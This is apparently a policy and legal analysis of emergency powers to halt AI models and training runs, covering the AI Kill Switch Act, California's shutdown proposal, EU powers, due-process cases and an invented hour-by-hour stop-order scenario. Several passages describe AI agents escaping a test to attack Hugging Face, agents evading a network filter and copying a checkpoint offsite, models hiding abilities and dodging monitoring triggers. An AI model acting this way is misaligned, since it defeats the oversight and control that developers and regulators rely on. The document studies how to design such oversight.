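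The company could go to court before the Secretary answered its petition, since the bill does not require it to wait. It could also ask the court to suspend the order while it considered the case, as federal courts can do with agency orders. The rule that a petition does not suspend the order applies only to the petition to the Secretary. A court that had not yet seen the evidence might still be reluctant to let the company restart a system that the government had called dangerous.

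A company that defies an order could be penalized up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Ignoring the order for a week would risk a penalty of about $140 million. The Secretary must give the company notice and a hearing before imposing a penalty, but the department that issued the order would hold the hearing. The Secretary can also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who may sue when the government believes a company has broken the rules or is about to. Such a suit is the only way the government itself would bring the matter to a judge.

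### Whether the bill reaches a model in training

It is doubtful whether the bill's definitions cover a training run. A covered technology is an AI system "developed utilizing" computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A run that has used $40 million of computing probably falls outside this definition, whatever the model can already do. A run that has passed $100 million may fall inside it, although "developed" could mean that development must be complete.

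The definition of a covered company is a bigger problem. The company must operate a covered technology, offer "such technology" to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model must meet these conditions separately, the bill would not cover a model in training, which has no customers or revenue, or even a newly released one. The sponsors cited Fable 5 as a reason for the bill, but on that reading no order could have covered it in 2026, because it came out that year and earned nothing in 2025.

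The sponsors probably intended a looser reading, in which revenue from older models brings a company under the law and the Secretary can then act against any of its large systems. On that reading, OpenAI or Anthropic could receive an order about a model in training. A new company that had spent billions on its first training run but had not yet sold anything still could not receive one.

The exclusion of structured testing raises another problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questioned whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because that incident began in an internal evaluation, and Anadolu Agency raised the same doubt. There is a good argument that the bill would apply, since it defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging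 Face's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the whole episode was still part of a test.

The three events of 2026 would fare differently under the bill.

| Event | Would it count as a covered incident? |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak behind the June order | Doubtful, especially if someone found it through testing and nobody had used it for harm |
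| Hugging Face attack in July | Disputed, because it began in a test but continued outside it |
| OpenAI's training run in September | Probably, if training does not count as structured testing |

An order against a run would also need a measure that could stop it. The bill allows an order to "shut down" a system and lets the Secretary require any proportionate action, though it does not mention stopping training. An order to stop the system from answering requests could also halt some runs, because in reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model learns from answers it produces during the run.

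The Secretary must update the definitions of covered technology and covered company by rule every year, and could use these updates to include training runs expressly. The Secretary cannot change the definition of a covered incident this way, so testing would remain excluded. As written, the bill could apply to some training runs by large established developers, but a company would have several serious arguments against an order.

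### The case for and against the bill

The sponsors argue that systems that act on their own, such as by moving money or running code, need a reliable off switch, and that the government needs clear authority to order its use. The June order strengthens this argument because it showed that officials will act without a law written for AI, and that the result can be a secret letter with no reasons and no appeal procedure. Even Anthropic, which protested the order, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

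The Kill Switch Act would provide some of that process, including a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a route to court. But it would not replace the export power that the government used in June. The bill has no exclusivity rule like FISA's, so officials who found its conditions inconvenient could send another export-control letter instead.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think-tank, doubted that the power would stop a rogue system, telling Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government was very unlikely to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion. The week between the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery supports his view, as does the bill's deadline for companies to report an incident, which is 15 days after they become aware of it. The power would be more useful against a system that remained dangerous after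 its developer had found the problem, particularly if the developer refused to act.

Thierer considered misuse more likely than success. People use AI models to communicate, so a government able to switch one off could silence speech, which the First Amendment protects. Reason compared the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of such fears. This concern deserves weight because the loss-of-control trigger is so loose. An official with a grievance against a developer could easily find some unintended behaviour in its models. Just Security reported that some observers already suspected the administration of targeting Anthropic in June, after the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, though there was no proof of this.

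Thierer also warned that companies might do only what the law required and stop competing on safety, and that American rules would burden American developers but not Chinese ones. The second objection is weaker for an emergency power than for rules that apply every day. Maintaining an off switch would be a continuing burden, but a shutdown order would affect a company only after an incident. Reason also called the bill a reaction to a single incident, which is hard to reconcile with the date on the bill's text.

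### California's immediate shutdown orders

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 16, in consultation with the state's emergency services office and a panel of four outside experts. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article citing Anadolu Agency, gives the proposal's main terms. State officials could halt an AI model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger passed.

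This trigger is looser than the federal one because officials could act on a threat before anything had happened, but stricter because they would need compelling evidence and, for most threats, imminence. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power applies when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. If a future law included that condition, officials would have to ask the company first. OpenAI's decision to stop its own run in September would probably have made an order unnecessary.

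The order would take effect immediately and stand pending judicial review, but the developer could challenge it in court from the start, without first asking the official who issued it, and could seek a temporary injunction. After every order, the emergency services office would investigate and update the state's safety guidance. This would create a record even if nobody sued, but it would not amount to retrospective approval because the office is part of the state government.

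The proposal suits a training run better than the federal bill does, because its trigger does not depend on past revenue, customers or an incident outside testing. According to Random Lengths News, the report also recommends independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Auditors could then give the state evidence about a model long before its release. The report further proposes a power to limit the use of AI systems to design their successors, which would necessarily apply during development.

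But news accounts describe the emergency power as a power over "models" and do not mention training runs. A legislature that wanted to cover training runs should name them, since a developer could argue that an unfinished model is not yet a model that the state can halt. A company based in California might also have its chips in another state. The order would be addressed to the company, but the company could contest how far California's authority extended.

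Other recommendations would help officials learn of an emergency sooner. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The report also recommends protecting contractors and former employees who disclose dangers, and requiring large developers to demonstrate that they could shut down their models. Anthropic welcomed the report's recommendations on independent evaluation but did not mention the shutdown power in its published reaction.

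### Powers in Europe

European Union law already lets officials restrict an AI model, though not through an urgent procedure. Under Article 93 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

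These steps suit a disagreement that lasts months. None of them allows an order that binds a company within hours, and they are a weak basis for stopping a run. The act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a very high threshold of training computation, so the Commission may know about a large run while it continues, but it has no clear power to halt the run.

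A company can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU courts within two months. The challenge does not suspend the decision, but the court may suspend it if the company asks.

The British government had not proposed a comparable law. Its September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on the most advanced models, and that month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

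### Who has to start the review

Surveillance laws mostly make the state bring an urgent case to the reviewer. The AI measures of 2026 leave this to the company.

| Measure | Who starts an independent review | Does the order continue meanwhile? | Deadline for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | No review procedure known | Yes | None known |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Company, in the D.C. Circuit | Yes, unless the court suspends it | None |
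| California proposal | Apparently the developer | Yes, unless a court suspends it | None reported |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Company, in the EU courts | Yes, unless the court suspends it | None |

California's entry is the least certain. "Pending judicial review" could mean that the state must take every order to court, but the only review that news accounts describe is a challenge by the developer.

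There is a reasonable argument for holding a hearing only if the company asks for one. An AI developer knows about a shutdown immediately, unlike the target of a secret wiretap. It also loses money every day the shutdown lasts and can afford excellent lawyers. If it accepts the order, a compulsory hearing may waste the time of judges and of the engineers trying to repair the system.

The June order shows why a company might not sue even when it thinks the government is wrong. Anthropic publicly rejected the government's reasoning but complied, described the order as a misunderstanding and worked to restore access. A developer that depends on the government for contracts, export licences or future approvals may prefer a quiet settlement to a judgment. The government may then repeat an unjustified order without any court having examined the first.

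Customers are also in a weaker position than the company. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the commercial model the government recalled. Under the Kill Switch Act, a hospital that relied on a disabled model would receive notice where practicable, but only the developer could petition under the bill or use its route to the D.C. Circuit. The hospital's interests could differ from the developer's, especially if the developer had a newer model to sell as a replacement.

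If a company did sue, the D.C. Circuit could ask whether a covered incident had occurred and whether the order was proportionate. Because the bill does not require an emergency, the court could not easily ask whether there had been one, which is the first of the three questions for a reviewer. A court reviewing a California order could ask about imminence if the legislature kept that condition.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

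At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu called for its passage that year in an August television interview (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the session ended on January 3. If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

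Their prospects improved with the midterm elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, and Moran became a co-chair of a new cross-party group on AI safety. But President Trump has rejected calls for new AI regulation, and 259 seats are 31 short of the two-thirds of the full House needed to override a veto.

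California's recommendations had no legal force, and the state still could not order an immediate shutdown. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could limit what California does. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November to let states keep stricter laws, but her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed.

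Under the EU act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. Of the powers compared here, only the Commission's powers and the American export controls were already law.

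## How an urgent order against a training run could be authorized and reviewed

The surveillance procedures in the earlier sections closely fit an order to inspect a training run that officials suspect has become dangerous. A mistaken order to stop the run does a different kind of harm, so stop orders need different remedies and a fuller hearing.

### Inspecting a run and stopping it

An inspection order would let officials copy the records of what a model did during training, read the engineers' messages about it, or test a recent checkpoint. Much like a search or a wiretap, it would give the state information the developer wanted to keep private, including trade secrets. Officials may also need to act in secret if they fear someone at the company would delete the records. The remedies for a mistaken wiretap, deleting the material and barring its use, would also suit a mistaken inspection.

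Copying a checkpoint to a government computer also adds another place from which someone could steal the model, so officials should test the checkpoint on the developer's own machines whenever they can.

A stop order gives officials no information, and the developer can contest it while it is in force. The developer can resume the run from a checkpoint, so the remedy for a mistaken order is permission to resume and payment for the lost time.

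An urgent order should never require a developer to delete its checkpoints. Deleting police recordings protects the person who was wrongly recorded, but deleting checkpoints would destroy months of the developer's work. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires a company to preserve the model's weights.

A stop order should also require stronger evidence than an inspection does. One engineer's unconfirmed warning might justify examining the run's records that night, and the records might then justify a halt or show that none was needed. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could use audits and on-site inspections after an order was issued to check that a company had obeyed it, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

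### American law on acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Due process usually requires some kind of hearing before the government acts. Four Supreme Court cases show when the government may act first and how soon a hearing must follow.

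In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the general test for what procedures due process requires. Officials had stopped a man's disability benefits after reading medical reports and his written reply, but before any hearing. The court weighed the importance of what he lost, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. It ruled for the government, even though people in his position waited more than a year after the cut-off for a final decision. One reason was that anyone who won would receive all the missed payments. In 1970, the court had required a hearing before welfare benefits were stopped, because people who lost them might have nothing to live on while they waited.

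Under this test, a government could probably halt a dangerous run before a full hearing. The developer's loss is large but mostly financial, and a promise of compensation would reduce it. The risk of a mistake is high when officials have heard only one side, but telephoning the developer and a judge would reduce that risk with little effort. A law that let officials skip both calls when they had time to make them would be harder to defend.

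The U.S. Supreme Court considered a much shorter sanction in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). After a test found a drug in a racehorse, New York officials suspended its trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days. The court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, because an expert's statement about the test was reliable enough for a temporary measure. But the law set no date for the hearing and then allowed up to 30 days for a decision, so Barchi could have served all 15 days before the state had to prove anything. The court held that this violated due process, and saw little or no reason for the state to delay the hearing once it had suspended him.

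A stop order could raise the same problem. If a law let officials halt a run for a week but gave a judge a month to review the order, the developer would usually suffer the full loss from the halt before the judge ruled.

The closest American model for a stop order comes from coal mining. Federal inspectors must immediately halt a surface mine if it breaks the rules and creates an immediate danger to the public. Congress had in mind the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a dam of mining waste collapsed in West Virginia and killed 124 people. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, a mine operator can ask the Secretary of the Interior for temporary relief, and the Secretary must answer within five days. If the danger is not imminent, inspectors must give the operator up to 90 days to correct the violation instead of halting the mine.

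In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed two rulings by a trial court. The trial court had blocked the immediate orders because it considered the inspectors' criteria too subjective, and it had required the Secretary to answer within 24 hours instead of five days. Three orders against one company had failed on appeal, and the company had lost a lot of money. The justices thought the successful appeals showed that the review procedure worked. A pattern of arbitrary orders might lead to a different result, they said, but three failed orders did not establish one. They also thought nobody had proved five days unreasonable or a shorter period feasible.

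The mining law also defines urgency well. A danger to the public is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct the problem. A law on training runs could adapt this by allowing an urgent order when serious harm is likely to occur before a judge could rule.

A banking regulator suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The law allowed 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this timetable in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The court said the acceptable delay depended on the harm to the person, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood of a mistake. It gave the most weight to the charges, because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

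| Case | What the government could do before a hearing | Time until a hearing or decision | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathews v. Eldridge* | End disability benefits | More than a year in practice | Upheld |
| *Barry v. Barchi* | Suspend a trainer for 15 days | No date for a hearing, then up to 30 days to decide | Violated due process |
| *Hodel* | Halt a dangerous mine | 5 days to answer a request for relief, and the order expires after 30 days without a public hearing | Upheld |
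| *Mallen* | Suspend a bank officer facing criminal charges | 30 days to a hearing, then 60 to decide | Upheld |

The Constitution therefore leaves legislators a lot of freedom, and a 72-hour deadline would be much stricter than anything the court required in these cases. The justices in *Mallen* warned against deciding too quickly, because a regulator in doubt may leave a suspension in place. A judge with only three days to study a training run could likewise leave the order in place. The law should make the government prove its case, so that the order ends if the judge is still unsure.

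These cases also leave two gaps that a statute would have to fill. One is what happens if a reviewer misses the deadline. In Environmental Law Reporter's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), the Secretary had not answered within five days, and the court excused the mine operator from pursuing further remedies inside the department. That makes it easier for a company to sue, but an order that expired automatically at the deadline would protect the company without a lawsuit.

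The other gap is compensation. Justice Lewis Powell noted in *Hodel* that mine owners could still claim payment if a particular order amounted to a taking of their property. A developer might find it difficult to make such a claim over a three-day halt to a training run. The court in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* upheld the mining orders partly because the government only halted an activity temporarily and did not take physical control of the property. A developer could therefore count on compensation only if the statute promised it.

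### Proposed limits on emergency powers over AI

Several writers in 2026 worried that lawmakers were creating emergency powers over AI without settling who could use them. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected that the proposals did not make clear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover, or what would justify it.

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before a suspension. The company confirmed in October that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only the Commerce Department could request a suspension, and only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could order one. A suspension would require an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50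 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

The draft would bar every other department and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This suggests that the judge could halt a training run, although press reports describe the power mainly as control over a model's release and use.

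Critics found the threshold too high and noted that the company had drafted rules for itself. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* also describes letting developers pay the independent evaluators as a conflict of interest. The draft forbids payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again may still hesitate to report its client. The reports do not mention an urgent authorization for when no judge can decide in time.

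The Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, was concerned about state governors. Many state emergency laws cover any man-made disaster and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or seize private property. Legislators wrote them with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but a governor could try to use them against an AI company. Cato proposed these limits:

- a governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective findings, such as those of a technical body independent of the company involved;
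- the declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days;
- each declaration would have a fixed end date, and a renewal would need a new vote and new evidence;
- the law would list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan and Pennsylvania restricted their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law under which the governor had extended emergency declarations indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

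A legislative vote is a sensible check on a general state of emergency, but it cannot replace a judge's review of an order against one company. Legislators can decide whether the state still needs special powers, but they are poorly placed to decide whether particular computer records show what officials claim, and the company's popularity could influence them.

Cato would also require someone independent to examine a laboratory's internal warning before it could justify emergency powers. That requirement is reasonable for a stop order but would be too strict for an inspection, since an employee's warning may be the first evidence that anyone outside the company receives.

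### An invented case, hour by hour

The following case is hypothetical. No legislature has enacted the procedure, which combines features of surveillance law, the mining and banking cases, and the 2026 proposals.

On Friday, July 2, 2027, a developer in California is training a model on 100,000 chips. An independent evaluator monitors the run. At 3 p.m. it reports to the responsible agency that AI agents in the run have gotten past a network filter four times since morning, and that someone or something is copying the latest checkpoint to a server outside the company. At the current speed, the copy will finish at 11 p.m.

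At 4 p.m. the agency calls the developer, whose head of security says the transfer is a routine backup and refuses to pause the run. The agency has to make this call because the developer may have an explanation or solve the problem itself. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports a similar condition in the California plan: the state would intervene directly only if a company could not or would not act.

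At 5 p.m. the head of the agency telephones the duty judge, who takes urgent calls outside court hours. The judge can approve the order, giving it prior authorization, or forbid it, in which case the agency cannot go ahead. Here she does neither, because she finds both accounts plausible and needs technical advice to choose between them, which she cannot get before 11 p.m. The head of the agency may now act without her approval.

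At 6 p.m. the head of the agency signs the order. It requires the developer to save a checkpoint, pause the run, and not move or delete any copy of the model. A ban on outgoing transfers would have been milder, but the agents have already defeated the network filter several times. The developer may still use the chips for other work. The developer receives written reasons with the order, and the court's own system records the time.

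The agency must apply for retrospective approval by 6 p.m. on Saturday. In the application, it must state when it first learned of the problem, why it could not wait for the judge, and why a milder measure would have failed. It must apply even if it has already withdrawn the order, so that it cannot halt a run for a day and escape review.

On Saturday night a technical adviser, whom the judge chose from the court's list, begins to examine the transfer records at the developer's offices. On Sunday afternoon the judge hears the adviser, the agency and the developer. The hearing is closed because the evidence includes trade secrets, but the developer's lawyers can see the evidence against their client.

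The judge must decide by 6 p.m. on Monday, July 5, which is a public holiday. If she does not, the order lapses and the developer may resume training. The British rule for urgent warrants counts only working days, so under that rule she would have had until the end of Thursday.

| Feature | Source |
|---|---|
| Independent technical finding | Cato Institute proposal, and the role of the grand jury in *Mallen* |
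| Developer has a chance to act first | California plan, as Al Bayan describes it |
| Call to a duty judge | FISA's immediate notice to a judge and the FISA Court's duty rota, with a power to refuse added here |
| Narrowest effective measure | California plan, as UA.News describes it |
| Preservation of checkpoints | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Written reasons for the developer | Added here, because the export order of June 2026 gave none |
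| Application within 24 hours | FISA as Congress passed it in 1978, and the EU's rule on live facial recognition |
| Technical adviser | FISA Court's outside advisers |
| Prompt hearing for the developer | *Barry v. Barchi* |
| Decision within 72 calendar hours | Adapted from Hungary's 72-hour limit on surveillance without the minister's agreement |
| Automatic lapse | FISA and the Bulgarian surveillance law |
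| Review of whether the case was urgent | British *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* |
| Payment after a mistaken order | Back payments in *Mathews v. Eldridge* |

The judge decides whether the case was urgent on Friday evening, whether the evidence justified a halt, and what should happen next. The result depends on what the adviser found.

Suppose an agent in the run had started the transfer. The judge approves the order and continues it for up to seven days, and any extension needs her approval. The agency must lift the order sooner if the danger ends, for example because the developer has closed the route the agents used.

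If the transfer was a backup, the judge refuses approval and the developer resumes the run. The government pays the developer for the time its chips sat idle, even if the agency acted reasonably on what it knew, because the developer did nothing wrong. As with a refused urgent warrant in Britain, the agency may not renew the order. It needs prior authorization for any further order based on the same facts.

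The hardest case is one in which the run was dangerous but the agency had time to seek authorization before halting it. For example, an evaluator might report the problem on Monday, and the agency might do nothing until Friday and then issue an urgent order. Surveillance law can punish officials for this kind of misuse by requiring them to destroy what they recorded. But a judge who punished the agency by letting a dangerous run resume would put the public at risk. She should instead continue the halt under her own authority and publish a finding that the agency misused the urgent procedure. The law could then require the agency to get prior authorization for all its orders for six months.

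### What the delay would cost

The cost of a halt depends mainly on how many chips stand idle and for how long. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, idling 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day.

| Length of halt | Where this limit appears | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Trial court's deadline in *Hodel* | $4.8 million |
| 72 hours | Invented case | $14.4 million |
| 5 days | Mining law | $24 million |
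| 7 days | FISA's deadline for applications | $33.6 million |
| 14 days | Cato's example for a legislature's approval | $67.2 million |
| 90 days | Banking law in *Mallen* | $432 million |

An order should halt a particular run and not a whole data centre, so that the developer can use the chips for other work and lose less. Saving a checkpoint before the halt would also reduce the loss. Otherwise, if the last checkpoint were six hours old, the developer would have to repeat six hours of computation, at a cost of another $1.2 million.

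A developer whose run is stopped loses more than the use of its chips. It must still pay its engineers, and its model may reach customers after a competitor's. The government could reasonably limit compensation to the cost of the idle chips and the repeated work, because nobody can reliably estimate what an unfinished model would have earned. Without such a limit, officials might not stop a dangerous run for fear of how much the government would owe. Compensation should also come from general public funds, so that an agency with a small budget is not tempted to defend a bad order to avoid paying.

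The cost of a halt looks modest beside the harm the proposals are meant to prevent. Anthropic's draft bill uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage. A 72-hour halt costs about 1.4 percent of that in idle chips, so it would be worth the money if it had at least a 1-in-70 chance of preventing such damage. A 90-day halt would need a chance of about 43 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify a short halt but not a long one, which is a strong argument for deciding quickly.

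Some harm also cannot be undone. The developer can resume a halted run a few days later, but nobody can recover every copy of a model that has spread to other computers, or contain a pathogen after its release. This favours stopping the run first and reviewing the order afterwards when the evidence is good.

An official can also use the calculation to defend any halt by imagining a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Ten mistaken 72-hour halts in a year would cost $144 million. The law should therefore require specific evidence about the particular run, and should not let officials substitute an estimate of how bad the worst outcome would be.

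### Where the procedure could fail

Officials could avoid the procedure. The NSA's programme after 2001 bypassed FISA's emergency clause, and in June 2026 the government used export law against Anthropic. It lifted those restrictions on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to The News International. Under a 72-hour limit, a judge would have had to rule by June 15. Officials could still choose a power without a deadline unless the law made this procedure the only way to order a training run stopped. Anthropic's draft contains such an exclusivity rule, which is obviously in a company's interest but would also serve anyone who wants a judge to review every order.

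An exclusivity rule would not prevent informal pressure. An official could call a developer and suggest that it pause a run, and a company that needed government contracts might agree. A judge would then have no order to review. The law could require officials to report every such request to the court within 24 hours, which would at least create a record. This requirement would be hard to enforce if neither side wanted to reveal the request.

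Late paperwork, the problem with the FBI's exigent letters, is easier to prevent when an order halts a training run. The agency loses the order if it doesn't file its application, and it cannot hide a late filing because the developer knows when the halt began. Inspections are more vulnerable because officials may get all the information they want within an hour. The law should therefore bar officials from using what they copy during an inspection unless a judge approves it.

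Urgent orders could also become routine, as the rise in British urgent warrants since 2019 suggests. The judge in the invented case has to rule on whether the order was urgent, which may discourage weak claims of urgency. Publishing every order and its result, with trade secrets removed, would let outsiders check for a pattern of abuse and give a court the evidence of it that was missing in *Hodel*. Even so, a nervous agency might prefer a quick halt to a slower application, especially after a public disaster. The best protection is an ordinary procedure that takes a day or two, because officials then gain little by declaring an emergency.

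A rigid deadline can also cause problems. In 2015 the FISA Court decided a new legal question without an outside adviser, partly because the time for approval had nearly run out. One solution comes from the banking law in *Mallen*, which let the suspended officer, but not the regulator, ask to postpone the hearing. A developer could likewise ask for more time to prepare its case, while the government would remain bound by the 72-hour deadline.

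### Objections

In the invented case, a judge would mainly have to decide who started a transfer and where the files went. Many people reasonably doubt that a judge can understand a training run well enough to rule on one, but this judge would not have to decide how dangerous the model might become. An expert can explain the transfer in an afternoon, and judges regularly decide such questions in hacking and trade-secret cases. In *Barry v. Barchi*, an expert's statement was enough for a temporary suspension, although the state still owed Barchi a full hearing soon afterwards.

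Three days might not be enough to settle harder cases. For example, if an evaluator reported that a model had begun to hide its abilities during tests, experts might disagree about what the results meant. The judge could then order further tests under supervision and let the undisputed parts of the run continue. An independent adviser may also be hard to find, since many experts work for a developer or one of its competitors. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), one recently signed California law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Advisers could come from that registry.

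An urgent order takes effect before the hearing, so Adam Thierer's objection in Reason that the government could not act fast enough is not a reason to remove the judge. Faster reporting would help more, since OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack was over. The California plan would require companies to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 24 hours, according to Al Bayan. Anthropic's draft would give an evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent threat. In the invented case, an evaluator that used all 72 hours would have reported the copying almost three days after it was complete.

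Even a 24-hour rule would be too slow for an attack that lasts minutes. No official could sign an order in time to stop it, so the developer needs automatic safeguards.

The most serious objection is that a government could use stop orders to punish companies it dislikes. A 72-hour halt just before a competitor's release or a sale of shares could do lasting damage, and paying the company for its idle chips would not make up for it. This kind of abuse is harder because the agency needs a finding from an independent evaluator, cannot choose the judge, and has to defend its reasons within days in front of the company's lawyers. If the agency lost several cases against the same developer, those losses would also be on the public record.

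These protections depend on the independence of the people involved. A government that appointed the evaluators, controlled the court's list of advisers and ignored rulings against it could still abuse the power. But a government willing to do that could also misuse export controls, contracts or criminal investigations, as critics suspected in June 2026. A stop order that involves a judge and a deadline is less open to abuse than those powers.

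### Prior approval and triggers agreed in advance

A duty judge could often approve an order before it takes effect. In the invented case, the head of the agency reached the judge six hours before the copy was complete, and the judge could have decided at once if the evidence had been clearer. Officials should therefore normally seek prior authorization, even on a Friday evening, and act alone only if the judge cannot be reached or cannot decide in time.

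A judge who is asked for prior approval and hears only one side in a twenty-minute telephone call will probably approve most requests, because refusing could seem reckless. If that approval were final, the developer would be worse off than under an urgent order with a full hearing three days later. Prior approval should therefore be provisional and expire after the same 72 hours. A different judge should hold the full hearing, since the one who approved the halt may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

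The developer and the government could also agree in advance on events that would stop a run automatically. A monitoring system might pause the run if an agent reached the internet without permission or a checkpoint began to move to an unapproved address. According to Al Bayan, the California plan would similarly require companies to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, including procedures for stopping training. Independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

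| Route | Who decides to halt the run | Likely time to a halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Duty judge | Hours | Judge may hear only one side |
| Urgent authorization | Head of the agency | Minutes after the decision | Officials may misjudge or misuse the power |
| Trigger agreed in advance | Nobody at the time, since the monitoring system acts | Seconds or minutes | Covers only dangers that someone foresaw |

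An agreed trigger leaves officials no discretion, so they cannot use it to single out a company. It may also need less review. In *Mallen*, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted a lower court's 1976 suggestion that a bank officer might not need a hearing if every criminal charge of a certain kind led automatically to suspension. The officer was entitled to a hearing because the regulator could choose whether to suspend. A developer that had agreed to the trigger would have even less reason to complain when it worked as intended.

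Developers would have an incentive to negotiate triggers that almost never operate, and engineers tired of false alarms might weaken the monitoring. A capable model might also learn to avoid the trigger events. Regular independent tests would find some of these problems, but an urgent power would still be needed for the rest.

The agreement also has to settle who may restart the run. If the developer could restart it alone, it might dismiss a real warning as a false alarm to keep to its schedule. If only the government could restart it, officials could turn a pause of a few minutes into a long shutdown without issuing an order. An independent evaluator could approve most restarts within hours. If the agency still objected, it would have to ask the duty judge for a stop order, and the 72 hours would begin when the judge or the agency issued it.
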